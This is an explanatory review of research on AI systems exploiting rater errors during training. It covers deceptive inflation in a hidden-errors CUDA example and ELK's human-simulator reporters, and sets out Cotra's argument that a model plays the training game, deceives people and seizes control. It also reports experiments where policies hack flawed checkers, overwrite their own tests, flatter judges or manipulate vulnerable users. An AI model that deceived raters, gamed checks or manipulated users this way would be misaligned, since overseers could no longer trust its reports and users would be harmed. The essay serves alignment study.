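The main theorem follows from this equation. Suppose one policy is truly optimal, another is optimal for the ratings, and neither is optimal by the other's standard. Switching from the first to the second raises the rated value and lowers the true value, so overestimation minus underestimation must rise. The rater therefore overestimates the second policy more than the first, underestimates it less, or does both.

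As usually stated, the theorem says that the policy with the highest rated value must show at least one of two failures relative to the truly optimal policy. A policy shows *deceptive inflation* relative to another if the rater overestimates it more and its rated value is higher. It shows *overjustification* if the rater underestimates it less and its true value is lower. Lang and colleagues compare overjustification, the less familiar failure, to a doctoral student who spends all of a weekly one-hour meeting describing last week's work. The adviser ends up better informed, but they have no time left to discuss what to do next.

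The theorem doesn't establish how large the errors will be or whether training will find the optimal policy. It is useful because it covers every case that meets its assumptions, including training directly on the raters' choices without a separate reward model. The result depends on the rater's belief being fixed. If the rater knew exactly which policy they were judging and reasoned perfectly about it, the policy's rated value and true value would be equal on average, even if the rater saw nothing.

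### A worked example

In one of the paper's examples, an AI assistant installs a graphics driver and then tries to install CUDA, a package that lets programs use the graphics card for general computing. Installing the driver earns 1 point. A working copy of CUDA adds 10, a failed attempt subtracts 5, and hiding the error message after a failure subtracts 1 more. CUDA installs successfully half the time.

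The rater reads only the log. A successful installation looks the same there whether or not the assistant has switched off error messages. A hidden failure and stopping after installing the driver also leave identical logs, which record only that the driver installed. If the rater thinks these two explanations are equally likely, the rater values this log at −2, the average of 1 for stopping and −5 for a hidden failure.

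| What the assistant does | True value | Rated value | Rater's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops after the driver | 1.0 | −2.0 | Underestimates by 3.0 |
| Tries CUDA and logs errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | None |
| Tries CUDA and hides errors | 3.0 | 4.5 | Overestimates by 1.5 |

The best choice is to try CUDA and log any errors, which gives 11 points half the time and −4 the other half. Hiding errors lowers the true value, but the rater then sees an ambiguous log, which they value at −2, instead of a failure, which they value at −4. Training on these ratings therefore favours hiding errors, which is deceptive inflation.

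This rater already thinks there is an even chance that the short log conceals a failure. But if the assistant always tries CUDA and hides its errors, the short log always conceals one. The rater would have to be more than five-sixths sure that a short log conceals a failure before the honest policy got the higher rating.

More suspicion can also cause the opposite failure. Suppose CUDA installs only one time in ten and the rater is 90% sure that a short log hides a failure. The assistant should stop after installing the driver, which is worth 1, but the rater values that at −4.4. Trying CUDA with open logging has a true value and a rated value of −2.5, while trying it with errors hidden has a rated value of about −2.9. Training favours the open attempt because the rater scores a visible failure higher than a short log. The assistant loses 3.5 points of true value to show that it isn't hiding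 anything, which is called overjustification.

Lang and colleagues also trained policies on the choices of a simulated rater. In the CUDA example, the policy switched from hiding errors to logging them exactly where the algebra predicted. This result confirms the calculation, but it isn't evidence that people form beliefs this way, because the simulated rater followed the model's assumptions.

Suppose a right answer is worth 1, a wrong answer is worth 0, and the rater either accepts or rejects each answer. Overestimation is then 1 for each false positive and 0 for every other answer, so average overestimation is the share of all answers that are false positives. Likewise, average underestimation is the share that are false negatives. In the earlier formula, the gain from making wrong answers look right is a rise in average overestimation. The theorem also covers pupils who give up unfamiliar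 but reliable methods because their teacher keeps marking the results wrong. Both their false negatives and their accuracy fall.

### Correcting for what the rater believes

In this model, the rater accurately rates the sequence they believe took place. The developers' mistake is to treat that rating as if it applied to the sequence that actually took place. If they knew the rater's beliefs exactly, they could try to infer the true values from the ratings.

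This works only if the ratings contain enough information. Two different sets of true values can lead the same rater to give identical ratings, and more ratings won't tell them apart. Lang and colleagues call what remains undetermined the *ambiguity*. The rater's beliefs form a matrix, B, that converts the true value of every sequence into a rated value for every log. The ambiguity is the set of changes to the true values that some assignment of rewards to states could produce and that B converts to zero.

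The CUDA example has an ambiguity of this kind. A visible success leaves the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages. Suppose the rater thinks the two cases are equally likely and values the log at 11. That rating fits the true values, which are 11 for both kinds of success, but it also fits values of 1 for success with open logging and 21 for success with error messages suppressed. If developers settled on the second set of values, training would teach the assistant to suppress error messages, even though the developers' model of the rater was perfect.

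A second example avoids this problem. The assistant installs Python and then NumPy, a package for numerical work. A successful NumPy installation leaves no message by default, so a silent log can mean that the installation succeeded or that the assistant never attempted it. But the rater's judgments of the other, unambiguous logs determine the value of not attempting the installation, and the value of a silent success can then be worked out from the rating of the silent log.

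Lang and colleagues tested the correction in four simulated cases drawn from these two examples. Ordinary training found the optimal policy in none of them, and training that accounted for the rater's beliefs found it in three. Only two of those successes support the method, because ambiguity remained in the third, which the researchers attributed to luck. They also constructed a case in which some values consistent with every rating lead to a worse policy than ordinary training does. However, they proved that without ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values.

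Outside such toy examples, nobody assigns a probability to every possible history of a computer, so in the later paper Lang and Forré describe beliefs using *features*, such as whether the hand grasped the ball or whether a proof is correct. A person values behaviour by adding up its features, each multiplied by how much they care about it. Their rating depends on the features they believe are present. If a rater praises the robot hand, a developer who knows the rater believed it grasped the ball can credit the praise to grasping and not to hovering in front of the ball. The same approach covers gaps in expertise, because a rater can see a whole proof and still misjudge whether it is correct.

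The ambiguity disappears if the rater's beliefs vary enough that every combination of features that can really occur is a weighted sum of combinations the rater believes they have seen. Suppose a rater cares about accuracy and clarity, but always believes that an answer is exactly as accurate as it is clear. Their ratings show how much they value the two together, but not how much they would value a clear but false answer, because they have never believed they were looking at one.

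Developers don't have a list of the features people think in, and they don't know the strength of each belief. Lang and Forré show that a less exact model of raters' beliefs can be enough if it can represent every set of values and ratings that the true beliefs allow, and if its own ratings leave no ambiguity. They suggest building such a model from the internal representations of a large AI model, but this is a preliminary proposal in a theoretical paper. Developers would also have to learn a good deal about how their raters go wrong, which is the third kind of knowledge that a policy can have and its rater can lack.

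### Learning the answer or learning the rater

A more direct remedy would be to ask the policy what happened, but to train it to answer such questions, developers would need a way to judge its answers, which is the original problem.

In 2015, Paul Christiano described two ways a system could generalise from human labels. Suppose developers train a system to label videos by what they show. It might learn to model the contents of the videos, roughly as a person does, or it might learn to predict which label a person would give. Both approaches give the same labels on ordinary videos. They can differ on a video that contains only a written offer of $100 to anyone who labels it an apple. A system that models the contents would not label it an apple, but a system that predicts people's labels may answer "apple" because a person might do so for the money.

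Christiano thought the outcome would depend on what kind of simplicity the search for a solution favours. A search for the shortest program would tend to find a predictor of people, while a search for the smallest circuit, where every step of computation adds to the size, would tend to find a model of the contents.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), illustrates the problem with an imaginary building called the SmartVault, which guards a diamond. An AI system controls the building's devices. Part of the system predicts what a camera will show after any sequence of actions. People judge the predicted videos, and the system carries out the actions whose video they like best. A plan that replaces the diamond with a fake, or makes the camera show a false picture, can win their approval.

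The SmartVault has the same problem as the robot hand, but its predictor must also have somehow represented the doctoring in order to predict what a doctored camera will show. More cameras would help, as the depth lines did, but sufficiently sophisticated plans might defeat those too. Christiano and colleagues therefore want to extract the information the predictor already has rather than rely on more cameras.

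They consider adding a *reporter*, a part of the network that uses the predictor's internal computations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?". Developers could train it on scenes simple enough that people are confident of the answer, and hope it still answers correctly in scenes people can't follow. This training could produce either of two reporters. The *direct translator* converts the predictor's account of events into human terms. The *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the video and the actions, and gives that as its answer.

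Human labels can never favour the direct translator over the human simulator. In scenes that people judge correctly, both give the right answer and get the same score. In scenes that fool people, the label is wrong, and only the simulator matches it. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 labels come from scenes that fool everyone in the same way. The translator matches 990 labels and the simulator matches all 1,000. Removing those 10 labels would only make their scores equal. Collecting more labels on scenes that fool people would increase the simulator's lead.

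A reporter can learn raters' systematic mistakes even if nobody is trying to get a high rating, but neither reporter can predict random slips. The danger comes when the SmartVault searches for plans that the reporter approves of, since a human simulator will approve of any plan that would fool a person.

Christiano and colleagues mostly set labelling mistakes aside and ask which reporter training would produce when the translator and the imitator of a person score equally well. They find it plausible at first sight that it would be the translator, since the predictor has already worked out what is going on and the most natural way to answer may be to put that into words. But the predictor might use concepts very different from ours, in which case imitating a person could be much simpler than translating.

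Developers could try to break the tie by rewarding a property they expect only honest answers to have. One proposal favours reporters whose answers change with the predictor's internal state. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample in which a reporter uses that state as a source of random numbers to pick any story that fits the video. Its answers then vary as required, but they are still guesses from a human point of view. Asking the model about its honesty doesn't help either. In an imagined exchange in *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, a model asked whether it is now completely honest works out what a person is most likely to believe and answers yes.

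These counterexamples describe failures that could happen but don't establish how likely they are. ARC rejects any training strategy for which someone can describe a plausible failure, but a rejected strategy might still work in practice. In *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, Christiano says that many optimists expect to find a way to get sufficiently smart models to report their beliefs honestly. He has tended to avoid the simplest version of that plan because he fears the model would learn to say what people would say.

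A commenter on *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* takes a position in between, and thinks a mapping from a model's internal vocabulary to ordinary language is more likely to carry over to new cases than the ability to make good decisions. If so, developers could rely on the model for factual reports and give those reports to the raters who judge its decisions. That would narrow the first kind of knowledge gap, although the raters would still need enough expertise to use the facts.

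### A policy that understands its training

In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, Ajeya Cotra, who co-wrote the ARC report, considers a policy that knows about its raters and can plan. She imagines a company called Magma that trains a model called Alex to do scientific research and engineering on a computer. Magma trains Alex on many kinds of task, using human feedback and other measures of performance.

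Cotra's argument assumes that companies race to build the most powerful models they can, that this method of training is enough to produce models that can advance science and technology on their own, and that companies work hard on everyday safety but take only basic and obvious precautions against an AI takeover. She considers the second assumption plausible. She adopts the other two to find out what would happen without special precautions, not because she believes they are true.

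Training makes Alex good at planning and gives it a broad understanding of the world, including the fact that it is a machine-learning model, how its training works, and the psychology of the people who designed it. Because human judgment has systematic errors, deceiving people earns more reward than honesty in many situations. Alex can recognise these situations, and training pushes it towards whatever earns the most reward. Cotra concludes that Alex will "play the training game" by taking care to look safe and helpful while deceiving people when that earns more reward.

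Cotra then argues that once the company puts many copies of Alex to work, people will lose track of what the copies are doing, and seizing control will become the best way to secure reward. She thinks it would also be the best way to pursue most other goals Alex might have. On her three assumptions, she considers a takeover more likely than not.

Deliberate deception removes one of the limits on exploiting raters' errors. Training can reinforce a disguise only after the policy has produced it, so the robot hand had to stumble on the right position. But a policy that could reason about its raters might work out a disguise and use it successfully on its first attempt, on a task that nobody had rated. Punishing the deceptions that people discover might not help much. Cotra expects that if Magma caught Alex trying to seize control and penalised it, Alex would become more patient and calculating.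 Honesty and undetected deception would earn the same reward, so the ratings could not distinguish them, just as they could not distinguish the two reporters.

The main objection is that training with rewards doesn't necessarily produce a policy that pursues reward. Training makes a policy more likely to repeat the kinds of behavior that scored well. A child whose teachers praise her for neat handwriting may write neatly for the rest of her life without caring about praise. Similarly, a policy that earned its rewards mostly by being honest might become habitually honest and stay that way even when it could tell that a lie would score higher. If it never tried lying in those cases, training couldn't reinforce it.

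Language models also learn from a huge amount of human writing before anyone rates their answers, and the usual penalty keeps them close to that starting point. Bribing or threatening a rater would be a large departure from it. Defenders of Cotra's conclusion can reply that the same writing contains much information about what persuades people, and that a policy doesn't need bribes or threats to sway a rater. Overstating its confidence or leaving out an awkward fact is a small change that ordinary variation between answers will eventually produce.

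The objection weakens the inference that if deception would score higher, the policy will seek it out. It doesn't apply to the simpler kind of exploitation, because the robot hand misled its raters without wanting anything. The two accounts predict different behaviour when the rater changes. Suppose a policy has learned to add footnotes because its rater never checks them, and a new rater checks every footnote but skips the calculations. A policy with a reinforced habit would keep adding footnotes until further training removed them. A policy that aimed at reward, and knew about the change, would immediately start hiding its mistakes in the calculations.

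## Which errors can a policy learn to produce on purpose?

A policy can exploit a rater error only if something in its own output makes the error more likely. This holds whether the policy has formed a habit or aims at reward. Here, "on purpose" means only that training has made the policy produce whatever triggers the error. A policy can't exploit random errors, but they still affect how fast it learns.

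### Why random errors mostly slow learning

If a checker's errors depend only on whether an answer is right, a single number describes their effect on training. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards, write it as

**J = 1 − (false-positive rate) − (false-negative rate).**

In the earlier formula, f is the rate at which wrong answers pass and 1 − t is the rate at which right answers fail, so J equals t − f, the reward for each extra unit of accuracy.

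Suppose a policy can solve a type of problem by two methods, one right 60% of the time and the other 40%. A perfect checker gives them average rewards of 0.60 and 0.40. A checker that accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones has a J of 0.7 and gives them 0.62 and 0.48. The gap shrinks from 0.20 to 0.14, or 0.7 times its original size. Only the gap affects training, so training still favors the better method, but it takes about twice as many samples to tell the two apart with the same reliability.

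When J is zero, the policy can't learn which method is better. For example, a checker that accepts half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones gives both methods a score of 0.5. When J is negative, training favors the worse method. A checker that accepts 40% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones gives the better method 0.48 and the worse one 0.52.

Experiments mostly support this account. Gupta and Joshi describe one in which researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions while training the language model Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics. Its score on a standard test still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. Training failed when half of the rewards were reversed, which makes J zero. However, another model, Llama-3.1-8B, collapsed with only 30% reversed, although the account predicts at worst slower learning when J is 0.4.

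Slower learning also means a worse policy if training stops after a fixed number of steps. In one set of runs with a fixed budget and a penalty for moving away from the reference model, random reversals lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. Part of that loss may come from the training set-up, which left out a common limit on the size of each update. J also doesn't fully describe the effect of random errors. On a programming task with J at 0.3, a policy scored 14.6 when most errors were false positives and 16.0 when most were false negatives. It scored 20.8 without errors.

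### Planted errors in arithmetic

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted mistakes in a perfect checker to study errors that a policy can trigger. They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, to work out sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Each model got about one in five right at the start. The flawed checker supplied the reward, and the perfect one measured how many answers were correct. The table gives each model's accuracy on 500 new sums after training.

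| Planted error | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

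Random errors did modest damage, though OLMo lost 13.5 points when the checker rejected half of its correct answers. Systematic false negatives did even less damage in the case shown, because the policies learned to leave out the marker that got their answers rejected. In an extreme case, the checker rejected every answer written in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo filled its answers with repeated English words, which the language detector failed to classify as English. Both models then learned arithmetic.

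Systematic false positives had far worse effects. When the checker wrongly accepted near-miss answers, it was accepting almost everything by about step 50. Training has nothing to compare when all answers get the same reward, so accuracy stopped rising. When the checker wrongly accepted answers containing "Certainly", the policy began answers with the word and then mostly solved the sum properly. When the trigger was "python", the policy wrote something that looked like a program and made up the number the program had supposedly printed.

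The formula from the first section explains why both words spread. The checker accepts every right answer (t = 1), no wrong answers without the word (f = 0) and every wrong answer with it (m = 1), so the gain from using either word is 1 − p. The term for lost accuracy, c(t − m), is zero because t and m are equal. A policy that stops being able to add as it learns to write "python" therefore loses no reward. Both words raise the reward equally and differ only in how they affect the policy's arithmetic, which the reward no longer measures.

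### Why some triggers do more damage

Egashira and colleagues call this relation between a trigger and real success its *conditional advantage*. They use the perfect checker to calculate each answer's advantage, which is its reward minus the average reward for answers to the same question, divided by the standard deviation of those rewards. The conditional advantage of a phrase is the average advantage of the answers that contain it. If one of four answers is right, its advantage is 1.73 and each wrong answer's is −0.58. A phrase that appears only in two of the wrong answers then has a conditional advantage of −0.58, while one that appears in the right answer and one wrong answer has +0.58.

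They trained OLMo many times, each time with a checker that accepted any answer containing a particular three-word phrase. Before training, they also measured the phrase's *initial trigger frequency*, the share of answers that already contained it. Four of these phrases show the range of results.

| Phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
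| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

A policy rewarded for "reason step by" repeated its instructions endlessly and never gave an answer. Phrases with a positive conditional advantage spread even when they were less common, because correct answers tended to contain them and training already reinforced correct answers. "Let me verify" was both less common and linked to failure, so it disappeared before the policy could learn to use it for reward. All of the phrases initially appeared in at least 5% of answers, so these runs don't show what happens when a trigger is very rare.

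A checker's overall error rate did not reliably predict the damage it caused. When the researchers narrowed the near-miss rule to accept errors on only one side of the right answer, the checker accepted fewer wrong answers at first, but the results were worse, especially for OLMo. This was probably because the rule now pushed the policy steadily towards guessing too high or too low.

A trigger's reliability also matters. When "python" worked only 80% of the time, training was much slower but didn't fully collapse, and the Qwen run began to fail and then recovered after about step 100. When it worked half the time, the policy didn't exploit it and learned almost as well as with a perfect checker. The formula suggests a possible reason. If a code-style answer is almost never right, a trigger that works half the time gives it an average reward of 0.5. An honest attempt averages only about 0.2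 at first, but more than 0.5 once accuracy passes 50%. If the policy passes that point before the trigger spreads, training starts to remove the trigger.

The researchers also tried using the perfect checker for some of the training steps. Using it for one step in ten undid most of the harm from errors that had caused a plateau. They needed it every second step to prevent a collapse. When they used it less often, the policy still collapsed, but more slowly. In most cases the policy never stopped using the trigger. It learned to include the trigger in correct answers too, so the flawed checker accepted every answer and gave no training signal. The policy learned arithmetic from the steps with the perfect checker.

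These results come from one kind of sum and from errors the researchers wrote by hand. Within that setting, the results are fairly solid, because the same pattern appeared in three repetitions, with two other training algorithms, and with a 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo.

### Seven flawed ways to score an explanation

Many answers, unlike sums, can be partly right. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues studied one such task in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026). A policy had to explain a security rule's decision to allow or block a request by citing the features of the request that determined it. Each request had ten features, such as the user's role and the tool it would use. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so a program can run the rule on all of them and compute exactly which features determined each decision. An exact score based on this computation rewards an explanation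 for citing those features and leaving out the rest.

The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter policy for 150 steps with the exact score and with seven flawed substitutes. Before training, the policy's true score on held-out rules was 0.731. Where the table gives two numbers, they come from separate runs.

| Score used in training | Final true score |
|---|---|
| Exact | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Checks only that the cited features are enough to fix the decision | 0.667, 0.639 |
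| Checks only that no needed feature is missing | 0.692 |
| Checks only that the explanation names the right decision | 0.714 |
| Misreads each feature 15% of the time, at random | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Can't distinguish some similar features | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Uses an outdated copy of the security rule | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Has a language model read the explanation | 0.865 |

The policy exploited only two of the seven scores, which measure whether the cited features are enough and whether any are missing. Neither penalizes citing too many features, and the policy learned to pad its explanations. One late example cited eight features when three had determined the decision. The padded explanations received 0.940 on the "enough" score when their true score was 0.667.

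The score that checked only the decision was worse at ranking explanations, no better than chance at picking the more accurate of two. But the policy did not learn to exploit it, because nearly every explanation already named the right decision and so got full marks. As a result, 137 of the 150 steps gave no learning signal. In the formula, m and f were both as high as they could be.

Random misreadings lowered the true score but gave the policy no error to exploit. With a 15% chance of misreading each feature, about 80% of explanations contain at least one misreading, and the policy's true score ended lower than it started. At 5%, it still rose, to 0.821. The last three flawed scores did little or no harm because they usually ranked explanations in the right order even when the marks were wrong. The language-model judge, for example, ranked about 9% of test pairs wrongly and tended to mark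 too low.

This suggests that a flaw is most dangerous when the score over-rewards something the policy can easily do more of. How much harm such a flaw does is much less certain. Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with different software and a second model. The "enough" score did some harm in all ten runs and clear harm in seven, but the loss compared with exact scoring was between 0.02 and 0.10, against about 0.22 in the original runs. They tested several explanations for the difference, and none accounted for it.

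### Length, tone and agreement

Many naturally occurring rater biases concern features that a language model can easily change. As an earlier section described, people gave too little weight to factual mistakes when answers were assertive. Raters can also favour long answers, or answers that agree with what the user already believes. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, note that earlier studies found some model judges that favour length, flattery and assurances of the answer's own quality.

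Whether a policy can exploit a length bias depends on the form of the bias. Egashira and colleagues tested a checker that accepted wrong answers if their length fell within a certain range. Most policies hardly exploited it, and the checker usually kept rejecting more than 70% of wrong answers. It was easier to exploit when the range was wide or close to the length the policy would have written anyway. A rater who prefers longer answers is probably easier to exploit than one who prefers a particular length, because each added sentence improves the rating a little and the policy doesn't have to find a specific length.

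A policy that exploits users' taste for agreement has to work out what each user believes, which the conversation often reveals. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of those users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

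An average over all users can hide an error like this. Suppose an honest reply wins approval half the time, while a manipulative one wins it 90% of the time from vulnerable users and 10% from others. If 2% of users are vulnerable, manipulating everyone would lower the approval rate from 50% to about 12%, and a developer who tested this might conclude that training doesn't reward manipulation. But manipulating only the vulnerable users would raise the rate from 50% to 50.8%. The overall gain is only 0.8 points, but it is 40 points in conversations with vulnerable users, and a policy that can recognise those conversations can learn to behave differently in them.

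Wang and colleagues measured how long a policy takes to find a judge's bias. They trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on two tasks: following detailed instructions and answering health questions. One judge model scored the answers, and a second added a bonus of 0.5 whenever an answer had some irrelevant feature. The researchers recorded the bonus separately, so they could see when the policy's reward began to rise because of the bias instead of better answers. The table gives the training step at which that happened.

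| Feature that earned the bonus | Following instructions | Health questions |
|---|---|---|
| Particular words | 116 | 91 |
| Phrases of blessing | Never | 68 |
| A particular format | 301 | Never |
| Praise for the answer itself | 478 | 460 |

Self-praise took the longest to appear, but it hurt performance a lot. The policy that learned it scored 23.7 on a separate test of following instructions, compared with 33.3 for a policy trained without any bonus. On health questions, it scored 36.1, compared with 47.4 for the policy trained without a bonus.

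The policy found a bias sooner when the rewarded feature was already more strongly associated with good answers. The researchers measured this association over the first 60 steps by dividing the feature's odds in successful answers by its odds in unsuccessful ones. The ratio was between 0.9 and 1.1 for the three biases found within about 120 steps, and a little over 0.5 for self-praise. Features that accompany good work may spread along with it, as the phrase "add the first" did in the arithmetic runs. This pattern is based on six cases, although it also held when the researchers changed the size of the bonus.

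In the two cases where exploitation never appeared, the researchers suspect that the feature was too rare in that kind of answer. Replies to formatting instructions rarely include a blessing, and a policy that never produces one can't learn that the judge rewards it. Exploitation might have appeared with longer training.

### Errors that come from the rater's state

Some systematic errors depend on the rater's condition. People may rate more harshly at the end of a long shift, or after hours of reading distressing material. Raters who work in the same conditions may drift in the same direction, so averaging their ratings won't necessarily remove the error. But a policy that writes a single answer can't choose when someone reads it or make the rater less tired. If tiredness lowers the rating of every answer equally, the policy can't exploit it by changing its answer.

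A rater's state may instead change which answers they prefer. Suppose raters accept wrong answers 40% of the time, except that distressed raters accept soothing ones 80% of the time. If a quarter of the ratings come from distressed raters, soothing wrong answers are accepted 50% of the time overall. Writing soothingly then raises the acceptance rate of the policy's wrong answers by 10 percentage points, even though the policy has no influence over anyone's distress.

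In a long conversation, a policy might also influence the user's state, for example by wearing them down until they stop checking. How much raters' moods affect real training data is an open question.

### Exploiting a bias that training never rewarded

In the cases so far, the policy had to cause a rater error by chance before training could reinforce the behavior. The previous section raised the possibility of a policy that already knows its rater's errors and exploits them without practice. Anthropic built such a model in 2025. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, reports a test of whether other researchers could discover the model's hidden aim.

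Researchers made up 52 biases for the reward models that developers use to train chatbots. In two of these invented biases, reward models gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate, even where chocolate made no sense, and lower scores to answers that told people to see a doctor. The researchers trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented articles, memos and papers that described the biases as fact. They then used examples and reinforcement learning to teach it to exploit 47 of the 52.

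The model began to exploit the other five too, although nothing in this second stage had rewarded it for doing so. It also responded to biases that it learned about during a conversation. The researchers gave it several news articles, one of which described a newly discovered bias, such as a preference for code blocks. They then asked about a different article. The model was more likely to add unnecessary code blocks when the article about the bias attributed it to reward models than when it attributed it to, say, mathematicians.

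A policy with only reinforced habits would not behave this way, so this model is closer to the policy that aims at reward. The model exploited untrained biases much less when the researchers left out the invented documents, so it seems to have been using information from them.

The experiment shows that a language model can learn to use what it knows about its raters' mistakes to exploit them. It doesn't show that ordinary training teaches this. The lesson was unusually clear, because the documents described the biases explicitly and the researchers rewarded the model for exploiting 47 of them. But real models also train on research papers and online discussions that describe raters' weaknesses, and a developer's ratings could accidentally reward exploiting some of them.

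### Will the policy ever find the error?

Many of these experiments begin with an error that the policy can easily reach. In ordinary training, such an error may not be easy to reach, because pretraining and the usual penalty keep a language model close to human writing, and the answers that fool raters may be very different from it.

This is a reason to take seriously Simplicia's suggestion in Davis's dialogue that the argument about predictable errors and the results on noisy labels might be true of different kinds of systems. A pretrained policy is a good candidate for the safer kind. The robot hand began by moving at random, so nothing in its starting behavior favored grasping a ball over hovering in front of it. A pretrained language model already gives sensible answers most of the time, and the ratings only have to adjust how often. If so, biased ratings would reduce quality somewhat,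 as Simplicia expects, but would not lead to catastrophe. A defender of Doomimir, her opponent, can answer that developers decide how far training may move the policy from its starting point. They have reasons to let it move further, because a policy that must stay close to that point can't improve much either.

The mathematics of the penalty gives something to both sides. In its usual form, the policy with the best balance of reward and penalty multiplies the starting odds of one kind of answer over another by

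e^(difference in reward ÷ β),

where β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose a disguise starts with a probability of one in a million and earns one point more than other answers. If β is 0.1, its odds rise about 22,000-fold and it ends up in roughly 2% of answers. If β is 0.05, they rise about 485-million-fold and nearly every answer uses it. Halving the penalty makes the difference between a rare fault and a takeover.

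That is the policy training would ideally reach, but training first has to sample the disguise. A run with 256 answers per step for 500 steps would have about a 12% chance of sampling it at least once. In experiments by Egashira and colleagues, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, an instruction-trained model, never wrote the word "python" during training, and the error that had ruined the other two models had no effect on it.

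Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested this idea on judges with natural flaws. The judges were language models that compared a policy's answers to mathematics problems with the correct ones. Some accepted an answer that was only an opening brace or the words "Thought process:". The researchers collected 14 kinds of empty answer that can fool judges. The policy, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, produced them in only 19 of 174,760 answers. When the researchers trained it without further preparation, it exploited none of the judges' flaws in 300 steps.

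They then mixed these empty answers into a set of examples and fine-tuned the policy on the mixture before training it against the judges. This time, the policy exploited a judge in 12 of 33 runs. In all 12, it first exploited the flaw with the highest *exposure*, which is how often the policy initially produced the pattern that triggers the flaw multiplied by how often the judge accepted that pattern. With 256 answers per step, a pattern that appears in 4% of answers and passes 60% of the time is rewarded about six times per step, while one that appears in 0.3% of answers and passes 90% of the time is rewarded less than once. The flaw with the highest acceptance rate was the first one exploited in only six of the 12 runs.

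All 12 runs used hard problems. When a policy gets most answers wrong, an empty answer that passes stands out from the rest of its group, so training reinforces it strongly. On easy problems, many other answers also pass, so training reinforces the empty one less. The factor 1 − p in the formula for the gain also suggests a weaker effect on easy problems.

These results support the sceptics about strange errors, at least for small models and short runs. They are less reassuring about a confident tone, longer answers and agreement with the user, which a pretrained policy produces from the first step of training.

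Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, studied how far a policy can safely move from its starting point. They trained policies to summarise online posts, using a reward model built from people's choices and penalties of different strengths for moving away from the starting point. As the penalty weakened and the policies moved further, people who judged the summaries at first liked them more. Beyond a certain point they liked them less, although the reward model predicted further improvement.

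Both sides can use this result too. Training helped until the policy had moved a certain distance, and a developer could stop there, as someone like Simplicia would hope. But further optimisation against the same reward model found its errors, as someone like Doomimir would expect. The human raters didn't share those errors and could still tell a good summary from a bad one, so their judgments showed the researchers where to stop. If the raters had made the same mistake as the reward model, their approval would have kept rising as the summaries got worse.

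A policy can also start out closer to an error than its developers realise, because they often train a new model on another model's answers, some of which may already contain a trick. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Countdown-Code*, using a task in which the policy could overwrite the tests that scored it, and Gupta and Joshi report the results. Six models learned from examples, only 1.2% of which contained cheating. Two of them, both from the Qwen family, began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their real performance collapsed. The others cheated little or not at all. Without the examples, two of eight models still learned to cheat, but their real performance levelled off instead of collapsing. The inherited cheating disappeared when the researchers kept only examples that had really solved the problem, rather than every example that had passed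 its tests.

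## What happens when models are trained on answers their raters cannot check well?

When researchers plant an error in a checker, they know what the policy might exploit. With natural raters they don't, so they need to score each answer twice, once with the measure that training raises and once with a better measure of quality that training never uses. If the first score rises and the second doesn't, the policy has probably learned to exploit its rater. This conclusion can be no more reliable than the second score, which has come from answer keys, people with no time limit, and stronger models.

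### Three minutes to check an answer

The best-known experiment of this kind with human raters is in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models and had people judge the models' answers before and after training.

One model answered questions from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset with passages of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments that language models process). It chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Three to five people working without a time limit had determined the right answer to each question. The other model wrote Python programs for problems from APPS, a collection with an average of 34 tests per problem. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem.

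No human rated the answers during training. For the reading questions, the researchers tried a specialised reward model trained on people's judgments of arguments about such questions, and a general one trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two models. For the programs, they had too few human ratings to train a reward model. People in a pilot study usually tried only two or three simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This reward correlated with people's verdicts (0.59) almost as well as those verdicts correlated with each other (0.63), and better than true correctness did (0.49).

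After training, 35 freelancers judged the reading answers. They had the full passage and three minutes for each answer. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

| Result | Reading, specialised reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in human approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
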